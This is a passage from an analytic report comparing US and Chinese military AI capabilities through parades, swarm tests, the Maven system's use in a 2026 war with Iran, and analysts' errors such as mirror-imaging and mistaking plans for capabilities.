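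Absolute measures also need reliable numbers, and Remler acknowledges that existing tests do not fully provide them. *Red Lines* says that the leading Chinese models solved about 50 percent of the problems in SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test. Six pages later it cites the same test as evidence that they can handle roughly three-quarters of such tasks, which would make them considerably more useful to a PLA programmer.

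## Fielded systems, parades and use in war

Analysts also study the systems each military has displayed or used, because model scores and chip counts do not show what software a PLA brigade or an American headquarters runs. Much of the evidence on the United States comes from the 2026 war with Iran, while the evidence on China comes mostly from a parade, state television and the official press, through which the Chinese government has an interest in making the equipment look good.

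### The parade of September 2025

On September 3, 2025, the PLA paraded about 100 types of equipment through Beijing, including stealth drones, large underwater drones and robotic "wolves". Two weeks earlier, Major General Wu Zeke, one of the organizers, had promised that everything on display would be "active-duty" equipment made in China.

Aita (2025), in *The Rapid Evolution of China's Air Power*, judged that a new stealth drone, which the PLA towed past on a truck, was "highly likely" to be entering mass production. Aita, a researcher at the Japanese defence ministry's National Institute for Defense Studies, relied on the officials' promise that everything shown was in service, and on the fact that the drone's maker had been showing similar designs since 2021. Many Western analysts had not expected this family of drones to be deployed at scale before 2029. Aita acknowledged that the judgment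 took the official explanations at face value.

Later reporting gives some reason for caution about Wu's statement. The GJ-11, another stealth drone in the parade, has a naval version. Photographs from about five months later show what looks like this version on the deck of a new assault ship, but Janes (2026) thought the aircraft was probably a mock-up and the version still in development. Wu's statement could still be true, since officials might call a drone "active-duty" when a unit has only a few to test, so the term is little help in judging how many the PLA has or how well they work.

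Aita also noticed that the new drone closely resembled the American YFQ-42, and saw this as a sign of rapid progress in using crewed fighters to direct drones. An aircraft's shape is some evidence about its stealth, but not about the software that would let an officer in the back seat of a J-20S fighter manage several drones in a fight. Aita had only official descriptions of that software.

Sullivan (2026) made a bolder inference about the underwater drones, counting eight extra-large ones at the parade and treating them all as "operational". Eight vehicles on trucks show at most that China has built eight hulls. Sutton, in *Chinese AJX-002 XLUUV underwater drone*, had better evidence for taking them seriously: China had been testing at least five such designs since 2022. Sutton also argued that China has no record of deception at parades.

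Sutton could estimate the AJX002's size from the vehicle carrying it, but nobody can estimate its autonomy that way. Autonomy matters more under water than in the air, because radio hardly penetrates seawater, so an operator can't easily correct a mistake. How much autonomy the drone needs depends on its job. The official commentary called it a minelaying system, according to Naval News' *China’s New Giant Underwater Drone Increases Naval Mine Threat Around Taiwan*. A drone that travels to a set position, drops mines and returns needs good navigation, but it doesn't have to recognize an enemy submarine.

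Visitors to the Zhuhai air show, which opens on December 7, 2026, will have the same difficulty. Xinhua's *China's homegrown Type 055 guided-missile destroyer ready for first public opening* (2026) says the show will include uncrewed aircraft and underwater vehicles, "as well as models of such equipment".

### One soldier and 200 drones

On January 20, 2026, the state broadcaster CCTV showed a test by the PLA's National University of Defense Technology in which one soldier controlled more than 200 drones. Many foreign reports, including Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026), were based on the broadcast. Particle.news' *China Publicizes 200-Drone AI Swarm Controlled by One Soldier* adds that each launch vehicle carried 48 fixed-wing drones, so the test would have needed at least five vehicles. It also notes that nobody outside China had verified the claims.

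The number of drones per soldier is a poor measure of autonomy. A soldier who gave each of 200 drones five seconds of attention would need almost 17 minutes to check them all, so the drones must have done most of the flying without help. But companies that stage light shows can fly thousands of drones from one computer, because each drone follows a path worked out in advance. A military swarm has a harder task, because it has to reassign tasks when it loses drones or when a target is not where it was expected.

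The developers said their drones could do something like this. They said each one carried software for negotiating tasks with the others, and that the swarm could plan routes under electromagnetic interference. The reports do not say how strong the interference was or whether the people producing it were actively trying to defeat the swarm. They also do not say how many drones crashed, how often the team had tried before, or whether any operational unit has the system. A university ran the test, so it is better evidence of research than of fielding.

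DroneXL (2026) called the test a milestone at a scale that American systems "have not publicly replicated", and contrasted it with the Pentagon's troubled Replicator programme. The United States may have matched it in secret, but the comparison is still some evidence in China's favour. The state-owned arms company CETC has since made a similar claim. Its engineers, cited in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026), describe 96 drones controlled by one person that can finish a mission together "even with zero signal". Two teams claiming similar results make it more likely that Chinese engineers have made real progress, but both claims reached the public through state television.

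The PLA has also publicized training against drones. Asia Society's *PLA Watch #14* (2026) describes a January exercise in which a navy unit played the enemy and sent in waves of attack drones at very low altitude while another unit tried to stop them with missiles and other defences. The exercise shows the PLA preparing ordinary units for drone attacks, but it provides little evidence about Chinese swarms.

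### The frigate Qinzhou

The Qinzhou, a Type 054B frigate, joined the Chinese navy in May 2025. In late March 2026, Global Times repeated a CCTV report that advanced AI algorithms gave the ship "near-zero blind spots in air defense" (*Chinese official media reveals new details on Type 054B frigate*, 2026). Majumdar wrote more carefully in *China reveals enhanced sensors, ASW role for Type 054B frigate* that the computing and AI tools were "intended to reduce" blind spots in detecting and engaging targets.

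The curvature of the Earth creates the most important blind spot, and no algorithm can remove it. A radar 25 metres above the water can first see a missile flying at 5 metres when it is roughly 30 kilometres away. If the missile travels at 300 metres per second, the crew has about 100 seconds to respond. Software can help by combining readings from several sensors and working out which weapon should fire. It can also add data from another ship or an aircraft that sees further, provided the link between them survives jamming.

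A near-zero blind spot could therefore mean several things, and the reports don't specify which. They also don't give the false alarm rate or the number of missiles the system can handle at once. The US Navy's Aegis air defence system has been able to engage targets automatically for decades.

Outsiders can check much more about the ships than about their software. Rahmat (2026), in *China constructs fourth Jiangkai III frigate*, used satellite pictures to identify the third and fourth ships of the class under construction. Rahmat (2026), in *Japan reports first detection of Type 054B frigate*, reported that Japan's defence ministry tracked one of the class into the western Pacific in May. So if the algorithm works, the navy will have a growing number of ships that could use it. Of the three Chinese cases, this is the closest to fielded AI, because the Qinzhou is a commissioned warship, but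 it also has the vaguest description of what the AI does.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir developed out of Project Maven. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how it combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It then identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and suggests a weapon and a line of attack. After the strike, it can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. Maven resembles the ride-hailing system for missile strikes that two PLA officers imagined in *PLA Daily* in January 2025. It also helps forces follow up quickly on a first strike, which the Department of War expected the PLA to struggle to do.

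There is good evidence that American forces use Maven widely. Every US combatant command already had it when a memo made it a program of record, which gives it stable funding (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026). By September more than 100,000 personnel were using it (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026), and in October the Marine Corps expanded its access (Vincent, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, 2026).

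In the war that began on February 28, 2026, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Pentagon officials said Maven helped plan and coordinate the strikes. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that use of Maven on classified networks rose 89 percent from one month to the next. Peak daily use of language models rose about 45-fold, to around 20 billion tokens (the word fragments these models process).

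These figures measure activity, and a program that rereads the same long intelligence report for every question uses many tokens without producing better answers. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of what the system had produced in Iran. Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir would comment on Maven's performance for Al-Monitor's *Five things to know about Project Maven* (2026).

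The number of targets struck doesn't show how well the military chose them. On the first day of the war an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. A preliminary military assessment found that intelligence maps still showed the building as part of a base. Klare writes that it is unclear whether AI played a role, and officials told The New York Times that human error was more likely. Whether or not AI was involved, software that speeds up targeting will also speed up mistakes if its maps are out of date.

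### GenAI.mil and other American tools

The Pentagon opened its chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and had added tools from OpenAI and xAI by September 2026. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) describes it as the Pentagon's main portal for AI tools, and quotes the department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, as saying that it is deploying "real, no-kidding frontier AI algorithms". Headquarters use chatbots mostly for paperwork, so GenAI.mil is better evidence of broad access than of an advantage in battle. Logistics falls between paperwork and combat. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that during the Iran war, technical experts built prototypes of dozens of apps while working alongside staff at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies.

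Commercial models have also moved into more sensitive work. C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) quotes a sworn statement by Stanley that xAI's Grok was running inside Maven to support targeting and intelligence. He made the statement for a lawsuit over a data centre in Mississippi, arguing that hindering xAI would harm national security. He therefore had good reason to stress Grok's importance, but less reason to make up its use in Maven.

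Neither American officials describing their own software nor CCTV describing Chinese drones is a neutral source, but reporters, courts and Congress can question the officials. That may become harder. President Trump recently ordered Stanley's office renamed the Super Intelligence Office, and *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that experts were urging the office to publish the kind of information it used to supply.

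### The Defense News assessment

In April 2026 Defense News judged that the PLA was using AI selectively and was being outpaced by the United States. Its sister title, Military Times, also ran the article, as *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026). The article opens with the Qinzhou's algorithm and mentions the 200-drone test, but the analysts it quotes did not think such announcements put China ahead. They expected Beijing to choose its AI projects carefully, without counting on quick dominance or short-term parity.

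Sophie Wushuang Yi of Tsinghua University said that Chinese academic literature was "frank" that China could not currently close the overall gap in military AI. Yi also pointed to the PLA's shortage of operational data and its centralized command, which is poorly suited to software meant to help junior officers make quick decisions. Sam Bresnick said that Chinese leaders want to surpass the United States but fear that AI could produce information that conflicts with the Party's ideals.

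These are informed opinions, but Yi's judgment about the gap relies on the same kind of Chinese self-criticism that Bresnick and Dahm had already studied, so it adds little independent support.

The article bases its strongest claim, that US armed forces have a "commanding" AI lead, on a misreading of a study from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy. Captain Kyle Dotterrer, who wrote the study, used "commanding" only for the national lead in data centres and investment, and went on to argue that these advantages "are less decisive than they initially appear".

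One analyst in the article, Chen Yi-fan of Tamkang University in Taiwan, disagreed with the general verdict and said that the PLA had taken the lead in AI for drone swarms, citing drone carriers already in service.

### Whether faster adoption and mass production matter more

Dotterrer argues that the contest depends on how quickly a military puts AI to use. Researchers publish their methods and companies release their models, so a breakthrough gives its inventor only a short advantage. The ability to turn shared ideas into working systems gives a longer one, and it requires computing power, engineers who understand military problems, and an organization that gives them the freedom to work. As an unflattering American example, Dotterrer cites an Army programme for AI specialists, whose officers have fared worse in promotions than the rest of the force although it draws some of the Army's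 best students.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China’s Diffusion Model* (2026) argues that China is well organized for this contest because military-civil fusion brings in commercial technology, which the PLA then spreads through further contracts and experiments. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* adds that a lead of a few months in models is almost meaningless if armed forces take years to absorb them.

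These critics can point to slow American procurement. Stanley said it could take 18 months to go from a broad announcement to permission to run software on Pentagon networks, while a strategy signed in January calls for new commercial models to be in use within 30 days of their release. The two periods cover different steps, but several generations of models could easily come out while a new product waits for approval.

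The evidence that China adopts military AI faster is much weaker. The Foreign Policy Research Institute relies on CSET's award notices, which show only purchases. Most of the suppliers won only once, though one would expect many repeat winners if the PLA were spreading successful products through follow-on contracts. Dotterrer cites the institute for China's advantage in adoption, so the two arguments rest largely on the same evidence. Maven was slow, taking nine years to grow from a small project into a program of record, but no comparable Chinese system is known to have reached 100,000 users. The PLA could have one in secret, or could be adopting many small tools that nobody has counted.

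Manufacturing scale is a better argument for China, at least for drones. Aita thinks that China puts quantity ahead of quality while the United States refines its designs, and that numbers could decide the opening phase of an air war. If a warship can stop nine out of ten attacking drones, two would get through in an attack by 20 and 20 in an attack by 200, and the larger attack might also exhaust the ship's missiles. Greater numbers help only if the drones can still find the ship under jamming. Factories can replace lost drones, but if the software fails, replacements running the same software will fail in the same way.

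### What combat experience can show

War tests software under conditions that a demonstration can leave out, such as tired staff, late or wrong data, and an enemy that hides. The Iran campaign exposed problems that the Pentagon might not have noticed otherwise, such as the need for a better way to plan operations around its stock of munitions over the next 90 days. Stanley also worried about whether the military could supply enough computing power to meet demand.

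But experience against Iran may not carry over to a war with China. The White House's list of targets includes more than 2,000 for command and control and 1,450 for industry. Factories don't move, so they are easier to track than ships and mobile launchers. PLA-affiliated authors also recommend attacking an enemy's networks early in a war, and The Cipher Brief warns that most military AI stops working without a connection. The U.S. Army's project to develop AI for such conditions, announced in March, is still at an early stage.

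The PLA can learn something by watching American wars. Asia Society's *PLA Watch #18* (2026) reported an increase in PLA commentary on American wartime use of AI. Chinese officers can study the pace of strikes and the published descriptions of Maven, though they can't see its logs or most of its mistakes. American experience also has gaps. Carlos Perez, a security specialist quoted by The Cipher Brief, thinks the United States is still learning from Ukraine about autonomous drones and how to adapt them during a battle.

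### Five military uses compared

The balance differs by function, so a single overall ranking would hide a good deal.

| Function | Evidence favours | How firm | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis | US | Firm on use, weak on accuracy | Maven in every combatant command; PLA known mainly from requests and research |
| Command support | US | Moderate | Maven's wartime use; PLA still seeking and testing similar tools |
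| Drones in mass | China, slightly | Weak | Public swarm tests and manufacturing capacity; no PLA combat use |
| Undersea sensing | US | Weak | Long-standing American advantage; PLA still commissioning ways to detect submarines |
| Cyber operations | US | Moderate for models, weak for operations | Tests of the best models; military operations mostly secret |

The evidence for the American lead is strongest in intelligence analysis. Stanley says commanders who once waited hours for new satellite images now get them within minutes, with possible targets already marked. If that is right, it shortens the delay that matters most in finding ships. Command support gets a lower rating because a suggested plan is harder to judge than a vehicle marked in a picture, and the Pentagon has published almost nothing about how good Maven's suggestions were.

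There is stronger evidence of China's drone production than of the AI in its drones. A single realistic exercise in which an opposing unit could jam and shoot at the swarm would be better evidence of that AI than another broadcast showing more aircraft.

China's large underwater drones are limited evidence that it is catching up under the sea, because laying mines is a different job from detecting submarines. The Chinese and US navies both keep their detection methods secret, so an important change in either country's favor could go unnoticed for years.

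In cyber operations, the best American models far outperformed Kimi K3 in the browser tests of July 2026. These tests are good evidence of what the models can do but much weaker evidence of what hackers can do with them, because hackers also need access to a network and patience once they are inside. Hackers affiliated with the Chinese state have already used AI in real intrusions, and they can use American models if they can get an account.

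## Mirror-imaging, and taking plans for capabilities

Western analysts who read Chinese articles, purchase requests and television reports often assume that the PLA thinks as Americans do, or mistake its plans for existing capabilities. They can also make the opposite mistakes of exaggerating how different Chinese thinking is, or assuming that the PLA will still be unable to do in ten years what it cannot do today.

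### What counts as mirror-imaging

Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), which grew out of articles for CIA analysts, defines mirror-imaging as filling gaps in one's own knowledge by assuming that the other side will act as the United States would in similar circumstances. One of its examples is from 1977, when US intelligence agencies had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts, especially those who knew the country least, dismissed the evidence because they could think of no enemy on whom South Africa could usefully drop a bomb. South Africa's leaders saw their interests differently and went on to build six bombs.

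Heuer accepts that an analyst with no insight into a foreign government may have no alternative to mirror-imaging, but advises against ever putting much confidence in the result.

The error is filling the gap with an assumption. Claiming that the PLA resembles the US military is not mirror-imaging if Chinese evidence supports the claim. The PLA does sometimes copy the US military. In *China C4ISR and Counter-Intervention*, Dahm (2024) told a congressional commission that the PLA's plan for controlling information in war "copies a well-established U.S. military playbook". The plan is to blind and deafen the enemy's forces, then pick them off with long-range weapons.

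Ordinary analogies are also mostly harmless. *Chinese Views of All-Domain Operations* (Solen, 2020) describes the Central Military Commission's role as roughly equivalent to the US Defense Department's. The comparison helps American readers and would mislead them only if they inferred that a legislature can summon and question the commission's members.

The opposite error is to treat Chinese strategy as the product of a wholly different kind of mind, formed by Sun Tzu and the board game Go. Dahm rejects this too, telling the commission that the PLA's approach to information is neither asymmetric nor uniquely Chinese. Chinese and American engineers also face the same physical constraints when they try to detect submarines, for example. Heuer's warning that people in other cultures "do not think the way we do" can encourage this error if taken as a general rule.

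### A loop that PLA officers use too

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, known as the OODA loop. The side that completes the cycle faster keeps its opponent reacting to a situation that has already changed. Probasco and colleagues use the loop to explain the PLA's purchase requests, and write that the PLA, like the US military, is trying to speed up its loop with AI.

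PLA officers use the loop themselves, so the vocabulary, at least, is not a case of mirror-imaging. Major General Zeng Haiqing wrote in 2024 that intelligent combat systems could shorten the loop. Wang and colleagues also cite Chinese research on matching an AI system's advice to the step of the loop that its user has reached.

The mirror-imaging argument holds up better in a narrower form: officers in two armies can use the same word for different procedures. A PLA commander shares authority with a political commissar, and a Party committee takes the major decisions, so "decide" may involve more people in a Chinese headquarters than in an American one. Wang and colleagues add that current AI is well suited to observing and orienting but much less suited to making tactical decisions.

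An analyst who assumes that software would shorten the PLA's strike process by the same percentage as the American one, without knowing how long Chinese approval takes, is mirror-imaging. In a hypothetical case, an American headquarters needs 40 minutes to find and identify a target and 20 minutes to approve the strike. Software that cuts the first step to 4 minutes reduces the total from 60 minutes to 24, or by 60 percent. If a Chinese headquarters also needs 40 minutes for the first step but takes 60 minutes to approve the strike, the same software reduces the total from 100 minutes to 64, or by only 36 percent.

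### Whether multi-domain precision warfare is a copy

Multi-Domain Precision Warfare closely resembles the Pentagon's Joint All-Domain Command and Control in that both depend on linking sensors, command posts and weapons across the services. C4ISRNET's *China developing own version of JADC2 to counter US* (2023) reported that US officials thought the PLA was developing the concept to counter the American project. The defence website Warrior Maven went further in *China's New Multi-Domain Precision Warfare Operational Concept Completely Mirrors US Strategy*, suggesting that the PLA was emulating the American approach completely.

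The PLA could counter an American network by jamming it, without building one like it. The dates are at least compatible with copying, since PLA writers began to discuss their concept in 2021 and Solen was already writing about the American project in 2020. But some of the underlying ideas are much older. Kim (2026), in *Multi-Domain Operations in System-Centric Warfare*, traces the PLA's view of war as a contest between whole systems to the early 1990s.

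Solen's study offers a better test, although it covers a related Chinese idea, "all-domain operations". On 31 December 2015, Xi ordered the PLA's ground forces to move from regional defence to all-domain operations. The US Army published its first white paper on Multi-Domain Battle in October 2016. The PLA therefore had the term first, but perhaps not the idea. "Domain" in PLA usage can mean a geographic area as well as a sphere such as air or cyberspace, and Solen thinks Xi may initially have meant operations anywhere in the world.

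By 2017 PLA authors clearly shared with the Americans the central idea of combining strengths in several domains to make up for weakness in one. They also wanted computer networks, and perhaps AI, to help scattered units cooperate without direction from above. However, the American concept also relies on mission command, in which junior commanders know the purpose of an operation and act on their own judgment when they lose contact with headquarters. None of the PLA articles Solen summarized mentioned anything similar, though the PLA had studied mission command for years and one army brigade had reportedly begun to use it by April 2020.

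The missing element would matter most in a war with heavy jamming. An analyst who expected PLA units to carry on independently after their network failed, because American units train to do so, would be filling a gap in the way Heuer describes. Solen's sources are too early to show how Multi-Domain Precision Warfare itself arose. Still, analysts have good evidence that the two concepts share some parts, but only weak evidence that the Chinese one is a complete copy.

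### Worries that seem to be missing

Wang and colleagues studied PLA publications from 2024 and 2025 and found little about several dangers that Western specialists often discuss: the spread of weapons of mass destruction, AI agents that escape human control, political instability and escalation. They called these omissions "potential PLA blind spots".

The charge of mirror-imaging has some merit here, because the list of worries came from Western literature. But Wang and colleagues wrote that they could not tell why the subjects were missing. They suggested that PLA researchers might lack interest in them, discuss them only in restricted journals, or leave them to civilian specialists. Some Chinese experts outside the military have written about them.

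The omissions are also less complete than the phrase suggests. Wang and colleagues themselves quote researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology who feared that autonomous weapons would lower the threshold for military action. This is a worry about escalation, although they directed it at an unnamed "hegemonic country". Most of the scholars Bresnick cited shared that worry. Senior PLA authors can also write publicly about very advanced AI. *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI* is an English version of a newspaper essay, apparently from January 2025. Hu Xiaofeng, who co-wrote the essay, held the rank of major general and designed the PLA's first large computer wargaming system.

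Engineers who write about missile guidance in American journals probably don't say much about escalation either. Without a similar search of American publications, the safest conclusion is that these Chinese publications, many of them technical, rarely covered escalation.

Wang and colleagues also looked for research on making military AI "politically reliable", which they expected to be a distinctively Chinese topic, but found no articles specifically about it. They suggest that PLA authors may assume that any AI the military uses will follow the Party line. The result is some evidence against the idea that Party ideology must dominate everything the PLA writes about AI.

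### American ideas that come back as Chinese thinking

PLA authors read American military papers closely. When American analysts read PLA authors, they can therefore mistake an American idea for independent Chinese thinking.

Solen's sources contain a likely example. In November 2017 Wu Zhonghe and Zhu Xiaoning published an analysis of the US Army's Multi-Domain Battle. Five months later they published a second article, on the PLA's own all-domain operations, in which they called for synchronized action to create and exploit fleeting opportunities. Solen noticed the similarity to the American idea of "windows of superiority" and described the second article in a paper written for American readers about Chinese views. But someone who quoted only that article could present it as evidence that the PLA had reached the US Army's conclusion independently.

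The main danger is counting the same argument twice. When two militaries share a view of future war, their agreement is some reason to believe it if they reached it separately, but adds no support if one took it from the other. Chinese admissions of weakness that rely on press reports of American tests have the same problem.

PLA authors can misread American ideas too. In 2017 an associate professor at the National University of Defense Technology dismissed Multi-Domain Battle as another name for hybrid warfare, and thought it had not surpassed "unrestricted warfare", an idea from a 1999 Chinese book. This is close to mirror-imaging by the Chinese side. Another author expected the Pentagon to have trouble coordinating what its services develop and buy. Solen suggests this author may not have known that the Pentagon already had a joint process for this.

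Analysts will expose many of these circles if they check a PLA author's footnotes and when an idea first appeared in each country. A borrowed idea can still become a real Chinese plan if the PLA pays for the equipment and trains units to use it. PLA authors' omissions and changes are often more informative than their borrowings, as the absence of mission command suggests.

### From an essay to a trained force

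An idea has to pass through several stages before it changes what the PLA can do in a war. The aspiration-capability error is treating evidence that an idea has reached an early stage as proof that it has reached a late one.

| Stage | What it shows | What is still missing | Chinese example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay | An author wants something | A method | Software that assigns missile strikes like taxi rides |
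| Research paper | A method works on the authors' data | A buyer | Predicting whether a drone is scouting, attacking or acting as a decoy |
| Request | A military buyer wants a product | A supplier | A "collaborative tactical cloud" for fire support and reconnaissance |
| Contract | A supplier has agreed to make it | A working product | Software that reorganizes swarms of underwater drones |
| Prototype | It has worked at least once | Numbers and reliability | The 200-drone test on state television |
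| Fielded unit | An ordinary unit has it | Practice and maintenance | The air defence algorithm on the frigate Qinzhou |
| Trained force | Many units can use it under pressure | Proof in war | No clear public case |

A project can be likely to pass each step and still be unlikely to pass them all. If 70 percent of projects survived each of the six steps in the table, only about 12 percent of essays would lead to a trained force. About 34 percent of contracts would, because only three steps would remain. Nobody knows the real rates. Wang and colleagues list as open questions how often ideas in PLA journals reach deployment and whether PLA research gives reliable early warning of what the PLA will field.

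Chinese researchers often state which problems they still have to solve. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC's Adaptation of Open-Source LLM for Military and Security Purposes* covers work with Llama, a language model that the American company Meta lets anyone download. The researchers complained that Llama's training data was too general for military use and contained too little Chinese. An accurate headline about a "Chinese military AI" built on Llama could still omit these problems.

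Projects do not always follow the stages in order. A secret programme may produce a prototype before anyone publishes a paper, and a PLA office can download a finished language model without commissioning one. The table is therefore more useful for judging a claim than for predicting when a system will appear.

### The parasite satellite

One of the best-documented cases of skipped stages concerns a space weapon, but the same thing could easily happen with a drone swarm. In its 2003 report to Congress on the Chinese military, the Pentagon cited a Hong Kong newspaper's claim that China had "developed and tested" a parasitic microsatellite, supposedly a small satellite that would attach itself to a larger one and disable it on command. The Pentagon said it could not confirm the claim. A year later it cited the same article, adding that China had tested the weapon on the ground and would soon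 test it in space.

Kulacki and Wright (2004) traced the story in *A Military Intelligence Failure*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. They found more than 70 versions on Chinese websites. The earliest, from October 2000, was by Hong Chaofei, a self-described "military enthusiast" in a small town in Anhui province, who ran a bulletin board full of tales about secret weapons. All the others appeared to come from him. A Hong Kong newspaper that had recently become a tabloid tidied up the story and published it in January 2001. An American research centre cited the newspaper in 2002, and the Pentagon followed.

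The story had some real technology behind it. In 1999 engineers at Tsinghua University openly described two small satellites for photographing the Earth. Hong seems to have taken their description and added a short paragraph on how such a satellite could attach itself to another. Kulacki and Wright searched a Chinese database of more than 10 million articles and found a single mention of a parasite satellite, as an exotic possibility for the distant future. In terms of the table, the story went straight from research on civilian satellites to a tested weapon, with no sign of a military request, a contract or a prototype in between.

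In February 2003 Hong posted an update that cited the Americans' reaction as a sign that China was nearly ready to deploy the weapon. Hong's own story had contributed to American concern, so this reasoning was partly circular.

Kulacki and Wright took no position on whether China was developing such a weapon. In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile, so it was working on ways to attack satellites even though the Pentagon had relied on a very bad source. Discrediting a claim about a Chinese weapon does not show that the PLA has nothing like it.

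### Weaknesses that did not last

American analysts have also been slow to notice Chinese progress. *Indigenous Weapons Development in China's Military Modernization* (Chang and Dotson 2012) examined four Chinese weapons that had reportedly surprised American observers. In 2003 the Pentagon expected China's attack submarines in 2010 to belong to three existing classes. In July 2004 a photograph of a fourth, the Yuan class, appeared on the Chinese internet. China's anti-ship ballistic missile also became operational sooner than expected.

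The J-20 stealth fighter is the most useful of the four cases because several people had published forecasts about it. American analysts had expected a prototype to fly in 2012, but one flew in January 2011. The aircraft entered service in 2017.

| Year | Forecaster | Expected entry into service | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | US Office of Naval Intelligence | 2015 | 2 years too early |
| 2004 | Lo Chih-Cheng, retired Taiwanese colonel | About 2010 | 7 years too early |
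| 2009 | Robert Gates, US defence secretary | Not before 2020 | At least 3 years too late |
| 2009 | He Weirong, deputy chief of the Chinese air force | 2017–2019 | None |
| 2010 | Wayne Ulman, US air intelligence | About 2018 | 1 year too late |

Gates later said the forecast had meant only that China would still have far fewer such aircraft than the United States in 2020. But Vice Admiral David Dorsett, then head of US naval intelligence, told reporters in 2011 that Americans had been "pretty consistent in underestimating" how soon Chinese weapons would be ready.

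The forecasts in the table are less one-sided than Dorsett's remark, since two of them were too early. Chang and Dotson also found no universal trend in the US government's assessments. They had chosen the four weapons because people called them surprises, which favours cases of underestimation and would have excluded Chinese projects that failed or arrived late. Even so, they concluded that US officials had been well aware of one of the four, the antisatellite missile.

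The best forecast of the J-20 came from a Chinese general on state television, the kind of source that careful analysts tend to discount. Even so, such statements are not reliable. China publicly opposed weapons in space while it was developing one, which Chang and Dotson think may have misled outsiders.

They give three reasons for the underestimates. American observers had an outdated picture of China's arms industry as bloated and unable to adapt, paid too little attention to Chinese technical journals, and underestimated how much civilian technology was helping weapons makers. All three could also distort judgments of military AI, which depends even more on civilian companies.

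Some weaknesses are likely to last longer than others. The PLA can reduce a shortage of labelled sonar recordings in a few years by paying people to produce more. Its leaders' reluctance to let junior officers act on their own will probably take longer to overcome, because it is part of how the Party controls the military. An analyst who lists both as "obstacles" without distinguishing them could badly misjudge the PLA of 2030, even if the list is accurate today.

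### Safeguards

Analysts can rank sources by authority even within a single medium, as Solen shows. The PLA's newspapers do not contradict the Central Military Commission, but some of their articles represent only the author's opinion. In assessing a PLA television programme, Solen gave more weight to the factual segments than to guest commentators from outside the military. Chang and Dotson warn that China's foreign ministry, which foreigners often quote, has no real say over military matters. Authority also depends on the subject, since a general is a better source on what the PLA intends to buy and an engineer is a better source on whether the software works.

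Analysts should also find the original text. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *New Questions About U.S. Intelligence on China* (2005) describes a quotation about antisatellite weapons that a US Air Force intelligence centre highlighted. The Chinese original was neither official nor authoritative, and the translation significantly changed its meaning. Kulacki's *Lost in Translation* (2006) compares such mistakes to compound interest because their consequences grow over time. AI may make the problem worse. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* (2025) warns that Chinese counterintelligence could use AI to produce convincing fakes for Western analysts who rely on public sources. A document's history, including who else knew of it at the time, may become better evidence of authenticity than its style.

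Stating how confident an assessment is helps only if it changes how people use the claim. The Pentagon admitted in 2003 that it could not confirm the parasite satellite story, then included it again in 2004. Congress would have learned much more if the Pentagon had named the source and said what stage the project had reached.

A large collection of evidence can also make analysts too confident. Heuer describes an experiment in which eight experienced horse-race handicappers predicted the results of 40 past races, first with 5 pieces of information about each horse, then with 10, 20 and 40. Their average accuracy stayed the same, but their confidence rose each time. Heuer acknowledges that more information sometimes improves a judgment. But someone who has read 9,000 PLA purchase requests has no more direct evidence of working systems than someone who has read 500, since both have read only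 requests.

Heuer's best-known advice is to look for evidence against one's favoured explanation. In an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, people saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to discover the rule behind them by proposing other sequences. Most tried sequences that fitted their first guess, such as 8, 10, 14, and became sure of a rule that was too narrow. The actual rule was any three ascending numbers, and only six of the 29 participants gave it as their first answer.

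An analyst who believes that the PLA is quickly putting AI into service can find a new request or drone video almost every week, but would learn more from signs that the projects are failing, such as the same unit advertising for the same product two years later or officers still doing by hand what the software was supposed to do. An analyst who thinks the PLA is stuck should look for maintenance contracts and operator courses.

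Heuer also recommends keeping a record of surprises, because analysts can explain away one unexpected event more easily than a pattern of them. The political scientist Abraham Ben-Zvi, whose work Heuer cites, studied five failures to foresee a surprise attack. He found that whenever reports of preparations for an attack conflicted with analysts' general assumptions about the enemy, the analysts trusted their assumptions. The belief that a centralized military cannot make good use of AI is such an assumption. It may well be right, but analysts should reconsider it if junior officers begin acting on software's advice in PLA exercises.

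Comparing old forecasts with what happened is the most direct check, but it is prone to hindsight bias. The CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen* warns that this bias leads critics who know the outcome to exaggerate how well they would have done. Analysts can reduce it by writing down their forecasts, with dates and probabilities, before the outcome is known. If an office calls 20 developments "likely" on the US intelligence scale (55 to 80 percent), about 11 to 16 should happen. The office was probably too cautious if all 20 happen and too alarmed if only five do.

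This works only if the forecasts are specific. Nobody can score a prediction that the PLA will be "intelligentized" by 2035, but outsiders could check a prediction that at least three army brigades will use the same AI targeting system in an exercise by the end of 2028, provided they can observe the exercises.

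## How the China comparison is used to argue for US programmes

Officials and company executives who publicly compare the United States with China usually want Congress or the Pentagon to do something soon. In six cases since 2021, the record shows what they claimed about China, what they wanted, and at least part of what they got. Some thought the United States had fallen behind and others thought it was ahead, but almost all concluded that it should move faster.

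### Nicolas Chaillan's "done deal"

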